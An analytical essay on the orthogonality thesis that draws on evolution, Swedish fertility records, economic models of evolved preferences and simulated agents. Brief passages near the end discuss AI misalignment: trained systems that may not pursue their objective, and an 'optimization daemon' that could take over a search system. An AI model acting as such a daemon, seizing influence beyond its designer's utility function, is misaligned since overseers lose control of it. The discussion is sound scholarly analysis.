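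Greater fitness also doesn't always mean greater intelligence. Selection removes motives that lower fitness, even if they would have made an animal better at gathering knowledge or energy. The sea squirt, for example, is fitter for digesting part of its brain. To conclude that a desire for fitness would make an animal less intelligent, Taylor has to add that the desire would lower the animal's fitness by making it worse at getting food, safety and other generally useful things. That seems likely for an animal that has to work out by reasoning that it should eat.

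An animal that had hunger and pain as well as a desire for fitness could survive on its ordinary motives and act on the desire for fitness only when it understood enough to do so. A human might gain a lot from this extra desire, though a goose would gain nothing. So the explanation works best for simple animals and leaves open why people don't have both kinds of motive.

#### Too abstract for genes to specify

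Genes influence how neurons grow and connect. They can link pleasure to sugar because the tongue has receptors for it, but no sense organ detects inclusive fitness. An animal would have to learn the concept, and the neurons that represented it might differ between individuals, so there would be no fixed set of neurons for genes to link to a motive.

Evolution has produced partial solutions to this problem. Newly hatched goslings follow the first large moving thing they see, which is usually their mother. Their genes don't describe her, but this simple rule and a little experience are enough to attach them to her. A commenter on Sotala's essay lists human drives that don't prescribe any particular behaviour, such as a desire for knowledge, altruism and fear of death. People have to reason about how to satisfy these drives, which is why an ancient fear of disease could eventually lead to vaccines.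 If genes can produce drives this general, abstractness alone may not rule out a desire for descendants.

Even if it did, it would support a weaker conclusion than Taylor wants. If no nervous system can hold a certain goal, that limits which goals the architecture can have, just as some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. But it doesn't show that any of the remaining goals makes an animal more intelligent than the others. A defender could restrict the orthogonality thesis to goals that genes can encode.

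#### A design that mutation never produced

Selection works only on variants that exist. The absence of large animals with wheels doesn't show that wheels work badly on flat ground, because there may have been no series of small changes, each useful, that led from legs to wheels. Similarly, there may have been no such series leading to a desire for fitness.

In that case, the absence is evidence about evolution's search but not about how well the design would work. The Minecraft example is different because the agent itself searched with the reward for winning as its goal, and its failure counted against that reward. Evolution's role is more like that of the researchers who tried out reward functions for Singh's simulated animals. If they never tried a particular reward function, we can't conclude that it would have failed.

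#### Too little time

Nobody could want inclusive fitness under that description before Hamilton defined it in 1964, two or three generations ago. Even a very useful mutation would have had little time to spread since then. If lack of time is the only reason humans don't have this desire, it might work well in them, and its absence would not be evidence against orthogonality.

People have had a rougher version of the concept for much longer, which weakens this explanation. Cannell mentions the biblical command to "be fruitful and multiply" and the old nobility's concern with bloodlines. People who cared above all about their descendants have presumably existed for thousands of years without replacing everyone else.

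They may have been slow to do so because selection requires inherited differences. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that parents and children tend to resemble each other in how many children they have. It also describes early data on the British upper classes, in which the correlation between mothers and daughters ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. These correlations are weak, and upbringing could account for part of them. A desire for descendants could therefore raise fitness in each generation and still spread slowly.

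The four explanations are compatible. A goose probably lacks both the concept it would need to desire fitness and the reasoning it would need to act on that desire, so nobody can observe how well a goose with the desire would do. Humans are more informative because they can understand the concept and act on it.

### Low fertility in modern Sweden

People in rich countries have fewer children than they could afford to raise, and the richest societies in history have some of the smallest families. Prosperity might be expected to produce large families, because in many small-scale societies, though far from all, people with more wealth and status had more children, according to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*.

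The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan explained this as a proxy that stopped working. He argued that humans evolved to seek wealth and status, and to weigh having more children against them, because for most of history wealth and status helped children survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, nearly all children survive, and parents can spend almost without limit on education that raises their children's status. So they have fewer children and invest more in each, although the investment no longer leads to more grandchildren.

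*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports that many evolutionary demographers thought modern low fertility might be adaptive if its economic rewards were large enough. A couple with two rich children might eventually have more great-grandchildren than a couple with five poor ones. To test this, researchers needed records covering several generations.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, used such records for people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They traced 98% of 14,192 births, excluded 139 people who had emigrated permanently before age 60, and studied the remaining 13,672. They used Swedish registers to find these people's descendants up to the end of 2009. The Uppsala group had 1.7 children on average, compared with 3.2 for their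 parents.

They found that children from small families did better at school and earned more. Compared with people from families of one or two children, those from families of seven or more had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, and were much less likely to go to university. These comparisons adjusted for birthweight, the mother's age and several other differences at birth. The advantage of a small family was greatest when the parents already had high status.

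Much of this advantage lasted into later generations, though it shrank. The original parents' family size accounted for 2.0% of the variation in their children's education, 1.1% in their grandchildren's and 0.3% in their great-grandchildren's.

Small families didn't lead to more descendants. Goodman and colleagues estimated the long-run fitness of each member of the Uppsala group by finding all their living descendants and predicting how many more children each descendant would have. They multiplied each prediction by the descendant's relatedness to the original person and added up the results. For example, someone with four grandchildren, each predicted to have 1.5 more children, would get 4 × 1/4 × 1.5 = 1.5 from them.

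Fitness rose in almost a straight line with the number of children a person had (a correlation of 0.84), with no sign of levelling off. If the theory of a delayed payoff were right, fitness should have been highest at some moderate number of children. Growing up in a large family didn't reduce fitness either. People from families of seven or more had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from families of one or two.

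The researchers conclude that small families help descendants socially but not genetically. Their data cover one generation from one part of Sweden and include no genetic information. Their measure counts only a person's own descendants, so it leaves out help that someone with few children might give to nieces and nephews. But the group was large and closely resembled the rest of Sweden in fertility and infant mortality, and smaller studies elsewhere had found similar results over two generations.

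#### Which proxy stopped working

A popular explanation is that people evolved to want sex, and contraception separated sex from reproduction. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* includes this explanation and Kaplan's theory in a comparison of evolutionary explanations. Contraceptive technology can't be the full explanation in Sweden, since most of the Uppsala group had finished having children before the pill went on sale there in the 1960s. Sotala adds that desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. Parents in many societies limited their families through infanticide or neglect, so people must also have wanted to keep children alive. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, which means a large majority had children or wanted them.

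Status is not a simple proxy for fitness either. In the Uppsala group, people whose parents had high status had slightly more children and slightly higher estimated fitness than people from unskilled families. The effect was stronger in men and didn't continue among their grandchildren. *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, a study of Japanese people born between 1943 and 1975, found that men with university degrees were more likely to have children than other men in every age group but the oldest. Among women born from 1956 to 1970, graduates were less likely to have children than other women. So high status can still go with having more children, but in Sweden, having fewer children in order to raise their status did not improve fitness.

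Having fewer children may once have been a good strategy. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) reports evidence of a trade-off between the number of offspring and their quality. The study used church records to follow three generations in Finland in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. The contrast with Sweden fits the idea that people kept responding to an old trade-off after it had largely disappeared, but the comparison is only suggestive because these are different populations.

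#### What the Swedish evidence means for orthogonality

Most people in the Uppsala group could have increased their fitness by having more children. They could carry out long plans, such as putting children through university, but those plans served other ends. This is good evidence for Taylor's observation that humans don't pursue fitness as such, even when they have the means. Their behavior resembles that of the agent that kept collecting keys when it needed chests, although nobody tested what these Swedes wanted.

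Humans' lack of a desire for fitness is weak evidence that such a desire would have worked badly. In twentieth-century Sweden, someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would probably have had more than someone with ordinary motives. If ordinary motives had an advantage, it must have been under earlier conditions or in animals that understood less. Similarly, rewarding the height of the acrobot's tip helped a weak learner but could mislead a stronger one. For humans who understand reproduction, wanting descendants may now serve fitness better than ordinary motives do.

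The study also raises a problem for Taylor's expectation that evolution will tend to arrive at especially intelligent goals. Education and income are useful for nearly any purpose, so they are reasonable examples of convergent means. Yet the Swedish families whose descendants had more education and income per person did not have more descendants. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) reports a similar pattern among Estonian women. Those with only primary education had the most children throughout the period, reaching an average of 2.8 among women born in 1959.

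Evidence from a few generations can't settle what happens over evolutionary time, and education isn't the same as intelligence. A large family might also have more total wealth even if each member has less. But selection favours whatever increases reproduction, which can include motives that lead to less instrumental achievement. Taylor would need a separate argument that reproductive success and instrumental achievement usually go together.

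### What evolution shows about trained minds

Yudkowsky and others have used human evolution as a warning about AI. Evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness, but humans don't try to maximize it, so an AI trained for some purpose may not pursue that purpose either. Taylor draws a different conclusion from the same observation, and some objections to the warning affect her argument more than others.

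#### Is fitness a target?

Sotala objects to the claim that evolution optimized humans for fitness. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. A simple gene has a light and a dark version, and the breeder starts with 36 light moths, 48 intermediate and 16 dark. All the light moths breed, along with 75% of the intermediate and half of the dark, and each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of its genes. The light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, while the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

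When a breeder selects for light moths, fitness only measures how strongly the breeding favours them. Sotala says that natural selection also favours particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it does so. When pollution blackened English trees, selection favoured dark moths, and when the air became cleaner it favoured light ones. He thinks we should ask whether organisms still pursue the particular things selection favoured, such as food, sex and the survival of their children. By that standard humans have changed very little, and he takes this as weak evidence that an AI's goals might also last as its abilities grow.

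This is a reasonable objection to treating fitness as evolution's purpose, but it doesn't undermine Taylor's inference. She calls inclusive fitness a standard for comparing organisms, which is compatible with Sotala's view that it measures the strength of selection. If a mutation had produced an animal that wanted fitness and was good at getting it, selection would have favoured that trait as it favoured dark moths in sooty towns, so her question about why we see no such animals would remain.

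#### Are humans an evolutionary success?

Cannell thinks the evidence points against the warning. He argues that, by any sensible measure of how well genes have copied themselves, humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. If intelligent minds tended to abandon reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier species that became intelligent and died out. He admits that this evidence is biased, because humans would not be here to consider it if they had been one of those species.

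One of his critics replied that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not their total number grows. Suppose a gene slightly helps its carriers reproduce, but each copy in the population slightly reduces everyone's reproduction, including that of carriers. The gene can spread to every member while the species declines. Relative frequency is the better measure for Taylor's purposes because it determines which motives replace others. It also makes the gap between human motives and fitness obvious. Some sperm donors have had hundreds of children with little effort or expense, yet most men who know this never donate.

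The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Cannell's essay, separated several claims that people were conflating. He thought evolution clearly shows that a learning process with a certain objective need not produce a mind that explicitly wants it. He also thought that someone almost certainly does want to maximize inclusive fitness, so such minds are possible. He thought evolution told us little about how badly a trained AI would miss its objective, because AI training works too differently. He agreed with Cannell that humans have so far done far better than complete failure at inclusive fitness.

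Cannell disputed even the first of these claims. He argued that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted reproductive fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists had a term for it. Byrnes answered that wanting something close to an objective may not be enough once new technology separates the two. If people one day copied their minds into computers, they might feel that their families had survived even though no DNA remained. We can't determine from past evolution whether that would count as success, because until now everything that spread genes also spread DNA.

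The Sumerian is the most awkward case for Taylor. If he counts as wanting fitness, evolution produced the motive she says is missing, and the remaining question is why it is usually mixed with so many others. If he doesn't count, because he cared about his family and not his genes, her observation is correct, but it concerns a goal so exact that hardly any animal could have it. Either way, the species' success doesn't refute her, because she could accept everything Cannell says about human numbers and add that humans achieved them mostly by wanting other things.

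#### Learning within one lifetime

Turner (2023) argues in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* that people rely too heavily on evolution when they could study how each human brain learns. The brain has its own reward system, which responds to things such as food and pain, and a person's values develop as experience adjusts the brain. This learning process resembles how AI systems learn more closely than selection among genes does, and it has happened billions of times.

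It is also a closer match for Taylor's notion of an architecture. Human brains are built and learn in much the same way, but equally able people come to care about very different things, including religion, money, mathematics and their grandchildren. This is some evidence for orthogonality within the range of goals that people acquire. But that range is narrow compared with all possible goals, and people who become very curious early in life may well become more capable because of it.

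## When selection favours preferences other than fitness

Nobody can observe how an animal that wanted inclusive fitness would do, but economists have modelled when an agent that wants only reproductive success would lose to agents that want other things. In these models, it may lose because it knows too little to pursue fitness effectively, or because its preferences change how others behave towards it.

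### A taste that makes up for poor information

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want things like food and sex for their own sake, when evolutionary success depends only on descendants. In their model, an animal makes one decision, such as whether to eat some food that is dangerous to reach. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It sees only a noisy signal of each probability, and a fixed rule turns the signals into estimates. Reproducing has a utility of 1 and failing to reproduce has a utility of 0. Eating can also have a utility of its own, y, so the animal eats if

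y + its estimate of p > its estimate of q.

If y is 0, the animal eats only when it thinks eating will help it reproduce. If y is positive, it also likes eating for its own sake. Natural selection favours the value of y that gives the animal the best chance of reproducing.

In one of their examples, an animal that doesn't eat always has a 1/3 chance of reproducing, but its impression of this chance is random and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If the animal eats, its chance of reproducing is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and it judges this chance perfectly. When the two options look equally good to the animal, eating is better by 1/6 on average. When eating looks worse by 1/3, the two options are equally good on average. The best value of y is therefore 1/3, because it makes the animal undecided exactly when eating looks worse by 1/3.

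The table gives the chance of reproducing in this example for an animal with the taste for food, an animal without it, and an animal that knows the true risk of going without food.

| | Wants only to reproduce | Also has a taste for food worth 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal with a worthless impression of the risk | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Animal that knows the risk | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The taste helps the ignorant animal but harms the informed one, which now eats however dangerous the food is.

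In general, the best y is 0 if and only if the two options really are equally good, on average, when the animal thinks they are. An animal that fully understood its world would do best by wanting only descendants, but any other animal will usually do better if it also likes or dislikes the action itself.

A slight taste for food can change only close decisions, so it can be useful even to an animal that usually overrates food. Suppose the true advantage of eating is 0.1 plus half the advantage the animal sees. When it sees an advantage of 0.6, the true advantage is only 0.4. But when it sees a disadvantage of 0.1, eating has a true advantage of 0.05, so the animal would be wrong to refuse the food, and a taste for food would correct the mistake.

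#### The assumption behind the result

The result depends on the assumption that the animal must use the same rule to interpret every signal, however reliable the signal is. Without this restriction, the animal could weigh all evidence correctly, and a desire to reproduce would be the only taste it needed.

Samuelson and Swinkels defend the assumption by comparing how easily selection can change tastes and beliefs. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the ones that eat the right amount, however complicated the effects of carrots are. Giving an animal inborn knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. The animal can't easily learn these facts either, because it won't have enough offspring to discover which nutrients lead to healthy births, and many generations of plenty may come before a famine.

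This also suggests that an animal needs to want something for its own sake only to the extent that it doesn't understand the thing's value. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to like courtship. Moths fly towards light, presumably because they can't work out that other moths will be there.

Samuelson and Swinkels use similar reasoning to explain why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms. Suppose a swamp contains poisonous snakes, and each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite but is otherwise uneventful. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe will learn nothing from the crossings they survive, and has about a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. Now suppose a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but nearly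 everyone who tries it survives and learns to avoid it. An inborn fear is most useful when an animal is likely to die before experience corrects its mistake.

#### Whether this explains the missing motive

The model supports Taylor's claim that an agent can serve an end better if it also wants something else. The two ignorant animals in the table have the same senses and the same rule for forming estimates, and the one with the extra taste reproduces more often.

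But this animal still wants to reproduce. In the model, the utility of reproducing is always positive, and selection would remove an animal that lacked the desire to reproduce. The model therefore explains why selection would add other tastes to a desire for fitness, but Taylor observed that animals seem to have the tastes without that desire. An extreme case comes closer to explaining this. If an animal has no useful information about either option and eating is better on average, the best taste for food is strong enough to settle every decision. The desire to reproduce then has no effect on what the animal does, so the animal could lose it without reducing its fitness.

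A defender of the orthogonality thesis could also describe the taste as a belief. An animal that adds 1/3 to the value of eating makes the same choices as one that wants only to reproduce but overestimates p by 1/3. On this description, evolution has corrected one mistaken belief with another and left the goal unchanged. The two descriptions differ once the animal learns more, because a false belief should then disappear and a taste should remain, just as someone can still fear a snake after hearing that it is harmless.

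Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people can also treat such feelings as evidence. A pregnant woman who develops a distaste for some food has reason to think it might harm the baby, even if she doesn't know how. Someone whose only goal was to have healthy children could take the distaste as a sign of possible harm and avoid the food for that reason alone.

Another possible objection is that natural selection doesn't optimise anything. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) describes it as applying a minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age, with no objective. This counts more against the claim that y will reach exactly the best value than against the claim that it will differ from zero. In the model, each small change in y towards the best value improves the chance of reproducing, so ordinary mutations that make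 an animal like food slightly more can spread one after another.

#### Why animals have preferences at all

Evolution could have given animals fixed behaviour without any preferences, and it did something like this with the goose that rolls an egg back to its nest. Fixed behaviour works when the right action is always the same. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) considers cases where the right action varies, using a problem like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. An animal might face this problem when several places have food and the best one differs from year to year.

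Robson shows that individuals can adapt quickly to any such set of payouts if their utility function comes from the expected number of offspring that each outcome produces. They can follow a simple rule of thumb and don't need beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, he proves that if a rule does as well as possible whatever the payouts are, its choices must fit this utility function.

An animal can have such a utility function without any concept of offspring, so selection for it need not favour fitness as a goal. A bird might enjoy each kind of berry in proportion to how much that kind usually contributes to reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that, in Robson's model, an animal that valued only actual descendants would have too few observations to learn from. For example, if eating one kind of berry gave a 2% chance of an additional chick and another gave 3%, a bird that valued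 only descendants would need thousands of trials to tell them apart, whereas a bird that enjoyed the better kind more could tell after a few meals.

### Preferences that others can see

The other mechanism doesn't require ignorance. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If both care only about profit, each does best by producing half the difference between 12 and the other's output. Both therefore produce 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

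Now suppose A's owner values each unit sold at 3 beyond the profit it brings, perhaps out of pride in the firm's size. This extra value affects what A chooses but is not part of its earnings.

| A's preference | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Likes sales, and B knows it | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Likes sales, but B doesn't know it | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 10 |

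If B knows that A likes sales, it expects A to overproduce, so it cuts its own output. That cut helps A more than overproducing hurts it, so A earns more profit than it would if it cared only about profit. If B doesn't know, it keeps producing 4, and A produces more than is best for its profit.

A firm that cares only about profit can't get the same result by announcing that it will produce 6. If B believed the announcement and produced 3, A's most profitable output would be 4.5, which would earn 20.25. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe A. The firm that likes sales is believable because it wants to produce 6. The stranded man in Parfit's example was in the same position as the profit-only firm, since the driver could see that the man would have no motive to pay.

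#### The general result

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that the duopoly is a typical case. They consider biases that can vary in strength and direction, such as a concern for the other player's payoff, which is altruism if positive and spite if negative. A player with zero bias cares only about their own payoff. In almost every game of the type they study, and for almost every such family of biases, a player facing an unbiased opponent benefits from some nonzero bias, provided that others can see it.

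The proof compares two effects. Having a bias changes the player's own actions, and it also changes how others respond. A player who already maximizes their payoff loses almost nothing from a very small change in their own action, just as someone standing on a hilltop hardly loses any height by taking a small step. But nothing makes the effect of the other player's response equally small. In the duopoly, if A values each unit at e beyond its profit, its profit is

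16 − e²/4 if B doesn't know, and

16 + 4e/3 − 2e²/9 if B knows.

With e = 0.1, A loses only 0.0025 in the first case and gains about 0.13 in the second. The best value of e against a rival that cares only about profit is 3, which is the value used in the table.

The theorem implies that if players with higher payoffs become more common, the population won't converge to players who care only about their payoffs. The kind of bias matters, because a little altruism may help where a little spite would hurt. Selection can also leave everyone worse off. If B can come to like sales too, the firms' preferences are in balance when each values a unit at 2.4 beyond its profit. Each firm then produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, compared with 16 when both cared only about profit.

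Heifetz and colleagues proved this for games in which players can adjust their actions by small amounts, so the theorem doesn't cover a choice between two fixed options. They report that the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found a similar result for some games with fixed options. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Players who care only about their payoffs therefore always defect. When preferences are visible, a population of these players isn't stable. Players who like to cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else could invade it, because they would lose nothing against the defectors and do better with each other.

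#### When preferences are hidden

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) also identifies a limit to this mechanism. Like several other works, it found that caring only about payoffs is evolutionarily stable when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences. A hidden bias can't influence other players, so it only lowers the payoff of the player who has it, as in the last row of the table.

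Most real cases fall between complete visibility and complete secrecy. Suppose B learns of A's liking for sales in one deal out of ten, both firms know when this has happened, and B otherwise assumes that A cares only about profit. A small bias still raises A's average profit, but the best value of e falls from 3 to about 0.27, where the gain is only about 0.02. Heifetz and colleagues also examined a game similar to the duopoly in which players see each other's biases with random errors of limited size. They found that biases survived there too, but couldn't extend the result to games in general.

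How clearly others can see a preference may matter more than how often they can see it. Dekel and his co-authors found that even rare signals could upset an otherwise stable outcome if each signal fully revealed the opponent's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that signals that reveal almost nothing don't have this effect, however frequent they are. This result concerns outcomes in which any player who changed their action alone would do strictly worse. So the mechanism is plausible for animals that recognise one another and show anger or affection, but much less so for animals that meet once and can't read each other's preferences.

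### Simulated animals with inherited rewards

The models calculate which preferences selection should favour, but simulations can let preferences evolve. *Learning and evolution*, a review of such work, explains why evolved preferences might help an animal to learn. Selection depends on a single measure of an animal's whole life, its number of offspring. The animal's senses inform it constantly, but only indirectly about how well it is doing. Evolution can connect this information to reproductive success by producing animals that turn what they sense into their own rewards.

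Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, built an early system of this kind. Their simulated animals inherited a way to evaluate situations, and learned during their lives to reach situations they rated more highly. The only outside feedback was natural selection. Populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone. This shows that selection can find useful rewards without a designer, but the experiment didn't compare these rewards with a desire for descendants.

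Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argued that such an evaluation has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates. Pain, for example, helps an animal only if the animal can learn to avoid its cause. This fits the earlier finding that the best reward for a simulated bird depended on the bird's limitations.

#### Inclusive fitness as a reward

A more recent framework gives learners something close to inclusive fitness itself as a reward. In the framework of Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, each agent has a list of genes, and the similarity h between two agents is the share of positions at which their genes match. An agent with genes 1111 and another with genes 1110 have a similarity of 3/4. Each agent's reward in a game is

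its own payoff + h × the other agent's payoff.

The agents played prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperating lowered a player's payoff by c and raised the other player's by b. An agent with this reward gains from cooperating when h × b is greater than c, which is Hamilton's rule with genetic similarity, h, in place of relatedness. The reward isn't exactly Hamilton's inclusive fitness, because it also includes the help an agent receives. This doesn't change the best choice in a single game, since an agent's action doesn't affect how much help it gets.

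In one experiment, Rosseau and colleagues used 64 agents, one for every possible list of six genes with two variants each. The agents could recognise each opponent but couldn't see its genes. They used Q-learning and considered only the immediate reward. They learned to cooperate with opponents who were similar enough and to defect against the rest, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the agents were rewarded only for their own payoffs, they all learned to defect.

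In the other experiment, the agents couldn't tell their opponents apart, so each had to treat them all alike. They lived in eight communities of eight, and every member of a community had the same genes. Some agents cooperated under individual rewards, but more did under the inclusive reward, especially when the benefit was large and agents had few connections outside their own community.

These agents learn well from a reward that encodes something very close to inclusive fitness, but the program did the hardest part for them. It had access to every agent's genes, calculated the effect of each action on every relative, and delivered the result immediately. Real animals have no such help, so the agents are not as clear a counterexample to Taylor's second step as they appear. The agents also didn't reproduce, so the experiments couldn't show whether this reward would spread in competition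 with a simpler one, such as a reward for helping whoever lives nearby.

Rosseau and colleagues plan to use a richer world in which agents must find food and water, fight and reproduce. One reward they propose is the sum, at every step, of an agent's genetic similarity to each living agent. They report that João Abrantes and co-authors used a reward of this kind in 2020, and that the agents trained on it learned to survive and reproduce. This is a stronger case of direct encoding because the agents had to discover what keeps their relatives alive, although the simulation still counted those relatives for them at every step.

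Direct encoding can therefore work when the feedback is accurate and frequent. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels, in whose model a well-informed animal did best when it wanted only to reproduce. It also suggests that real animals lack a fitness motive more because of limits on what their brains can detect than because of a defect in the goal. Taylor could accept this, because her claim is about architectures, and an animal's senses and memory are part of its architecture.

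### What changes as agents improve

The advantage of a taste that makes up for poor information should shrink as an agent becomes better informed. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the best taste for food falls from 3/8 to 1/8 when the animal's signals about food become more useful. But better information doesn't always reduce the need for a taste. In one example, an animal gains perfect information about the result of eating but still knows nothing about the result of not eating, and it still needs a taste worth 2/3. Samuelson and Swinkels also describe an agent that needs no taste in a situation where its information is relatively poor, but needs a distaste in one where its information is better. The need for such tastes disappears altogether only when the agent judges all the relevant options correctly.

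An agent may also keep a taste that is no longer useful, as people have kept their taste for sugar. The old taste can be a handicap for an intelligent agent, as it was for the informed animal that ate the food no matter how dangerous it was.

The advantage of a visible preference does not necessarily shrink as agents become more intelligent. Both firms in the duopoly already calculate perfectly, and the firm that likes sales still earns more than it would if it cared only about profit. If B became better at reading its rivals, A's preference would influence it more reliably. But greater intelligence could also weaken the effect, because a clever agent might hide its preferences or fake others, and its rivals would stop trusting what they saw.

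An intelligent agent may also be able to get this advantage without changing what it ultimately wants. Heifetz and colleagues point out that a player can hire someone with different preferences to play for them. An owner who wants only profit could appoint a manager who likes sales and make sure that B knows about it. The firm would then produce 6 and earn 18. This works only if B believes that the owner won't overrule the manager once B has cut its output. If the owner can't convince B of that, actually liking sales remains the better way to earn a profit.

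This doesn't make a liking for sales an especially intelligent goal in the sense Taylor needs. Money is useful for almost any purpose, so the firm that likes sales scores higher on instrumental achievement. But it doesn't plan better than a firm that cares only about profit, and its advantage depends on having a rival that notices this preference and gives way.

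## Whether an orthogonal architecture exists, and whether it matters

Taylor concedes that the steelman is true, but she may be conceding too much by her own measure of intelligence. Her generalisation to almost all architectures also needs more support than two cases can give.

### The case for the steelman

The natural candidate for an orthogonal architecture is a planner whose model, search procedure and utility function are separate parts. A designer can turn a paperclip maximizer into a staple maximizer by replacing the line that counts paperclips with one that counts staples. The model still contains the same facts about steel, and the search considers as many plans as before.

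Yudkowsky points out that researchers can write down complete formulas for agents of this kind if they ignore limits on computation. The formulas describe agents larger than their environments and work with any utility function the designer inserts. These agents are counterexamples to the claim that every possible mind must come to value all sapient life.

The simplest formulas describe agents that can't modify themselves, so they don't show whether an agent able to rewrite its own program would drift towards one particular goal. Researchers have studied this with "tiling" agents, which can build successors that share their goals. Yudkowsky reports that by early 2017 researchers had specified agents that reason about themselves, keep their goals stable and can have any utility function. These agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they consider.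 If a statement of size n took 2^(2^n) steps, one of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of size 10 about 10^308, far more than any computer could perform.

He argues that even these impractical agents shift the burden of proof to anyone who expects all AIs to become benevolent. That person must claim that researchers could make the design efficient for protecting sapient life but never for making paperclips. Taylor doesn't claim this, and she could reply that any efficient version will rely on shortcuts, which usually suit some goals better than others.

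A designer could satisfy the steelman much more simply for a finite list of goals. Suppose she has a brilliant paperclip maximizer and an equally brilliant staple maximizer with a completely different design. She could store both programs in one machine and add a switch that selects which one runs. The switch would change the machine's goal without changing its intelligence. If this machine counts as one architecture, the steelman follows from the existence form for any finite list of goals. If it doesn't, a defender has to say how much of a design the agents must share.

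### Why a replaceable goal may not be independent of intelligence

Taylor warns that a setting can look like an agent's final goal without being orthogonal to its intelligence. If intelligence means instrumental achievement, even a planner with unlimited computation is not orthogonal across all goals, because it would score badly on that measure if its goal were to die as fast as possible.

A defender could narrow the thesis to goals for which resources are about equally useful. Alternatively, they could measure the quality of the planning. A planner with separate parts would then be orthogonal almost by construction, but this measure again assumes that agents have separate parts.

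Taylor leaves open whether some "universal agent architecture" has no especially intelligent goals, but she thinks it would be difficult to find, partly because a goal can look ordinary in one architecture and special in another. If an agent that believed in Newtonian physics watched a quantum-mechanical agent with a randomly chosen goal, it might conclude that the other agent strongly preferred some very particular arrangement of matter.

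Taylor also doubts that simple separations between beliefs and values would hold up under large amounts of computation. A system that searches through huge numbers of programs for good predictors may find one that is an agent and predicts well in order to gain influence. That program, called an optimization daemon, could then take over, and the system would no longer serve the utility function its designer gave it. Her examples are theoretical, so they are a reason to distrust simple designs but don't show that every design would fail.

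### What separability costs

Engineers know how to build planners, but they often build agents without separate parts for goals and planning, because reusing stored solutions takes less computation than planning from scratch each time. Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* calls this amortizing planning, since the computation used to find a solution is spread over every later use of it.

Suppose a delivery robot has a map of a town, chooses among four directions at each corner, and needs to plan ten moves ahead. A simple planner checks all 4^10 (about a million) sequences of moves before each decision. The table compares this planner with a policy whose training takes as much computation as checking 500 million sequences.

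| | Planner | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Work before the first decision | None | 500 million sequences |
| Work for each decision | About 1 million sequences | Looking up a stored answer |
| Work after a change of goal | Replacing the scoring rule | Another 500 million sequences |

After fewer than 500 decisions, the policy has used less computation in total than the planner. But if the owner switches the goal to collecting litter, a robot using the planner can start at the next corner, while one using the policy keeps driving to delivery addresses until someone retrains the policy. The owner can't prepare a policy for every goal in advance, because if a goal is any set of corners for the robot to visit, a town with 100 corners allows about 10^30 goals.

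Training for a single reward can also limit what the agent learns about the world. The delivery robot's network may never record which streets are shady, because shade doesn't affect deliveries. If the owner later wants it to carry ice cream, adding a planner won't help until the robot has learned about shade. An agent ready for any goal would have to gather and keep all the information any goal might require.

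One reader of Millidge's essay pointed out that planners with limited computation have a similar problem. An agent whose goal involves metal will learn more about metallurgy and less about primes than an agent whose goal involves prime numbers. Metallurgy is probably more useful for harnessing energy, so the two agents might differ in how well they achieve instrumental goals even if they began with identical models and search procedures.

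Millidge describes the trade-off between flexibility and efficiency as a curve, and nobody knows its shape for very capable systems. If such systems lose little efficiency by being flexible, one or several fully general systems might handle most tasks. If they lose a lot, there might be a very large number of specialised systems instead.

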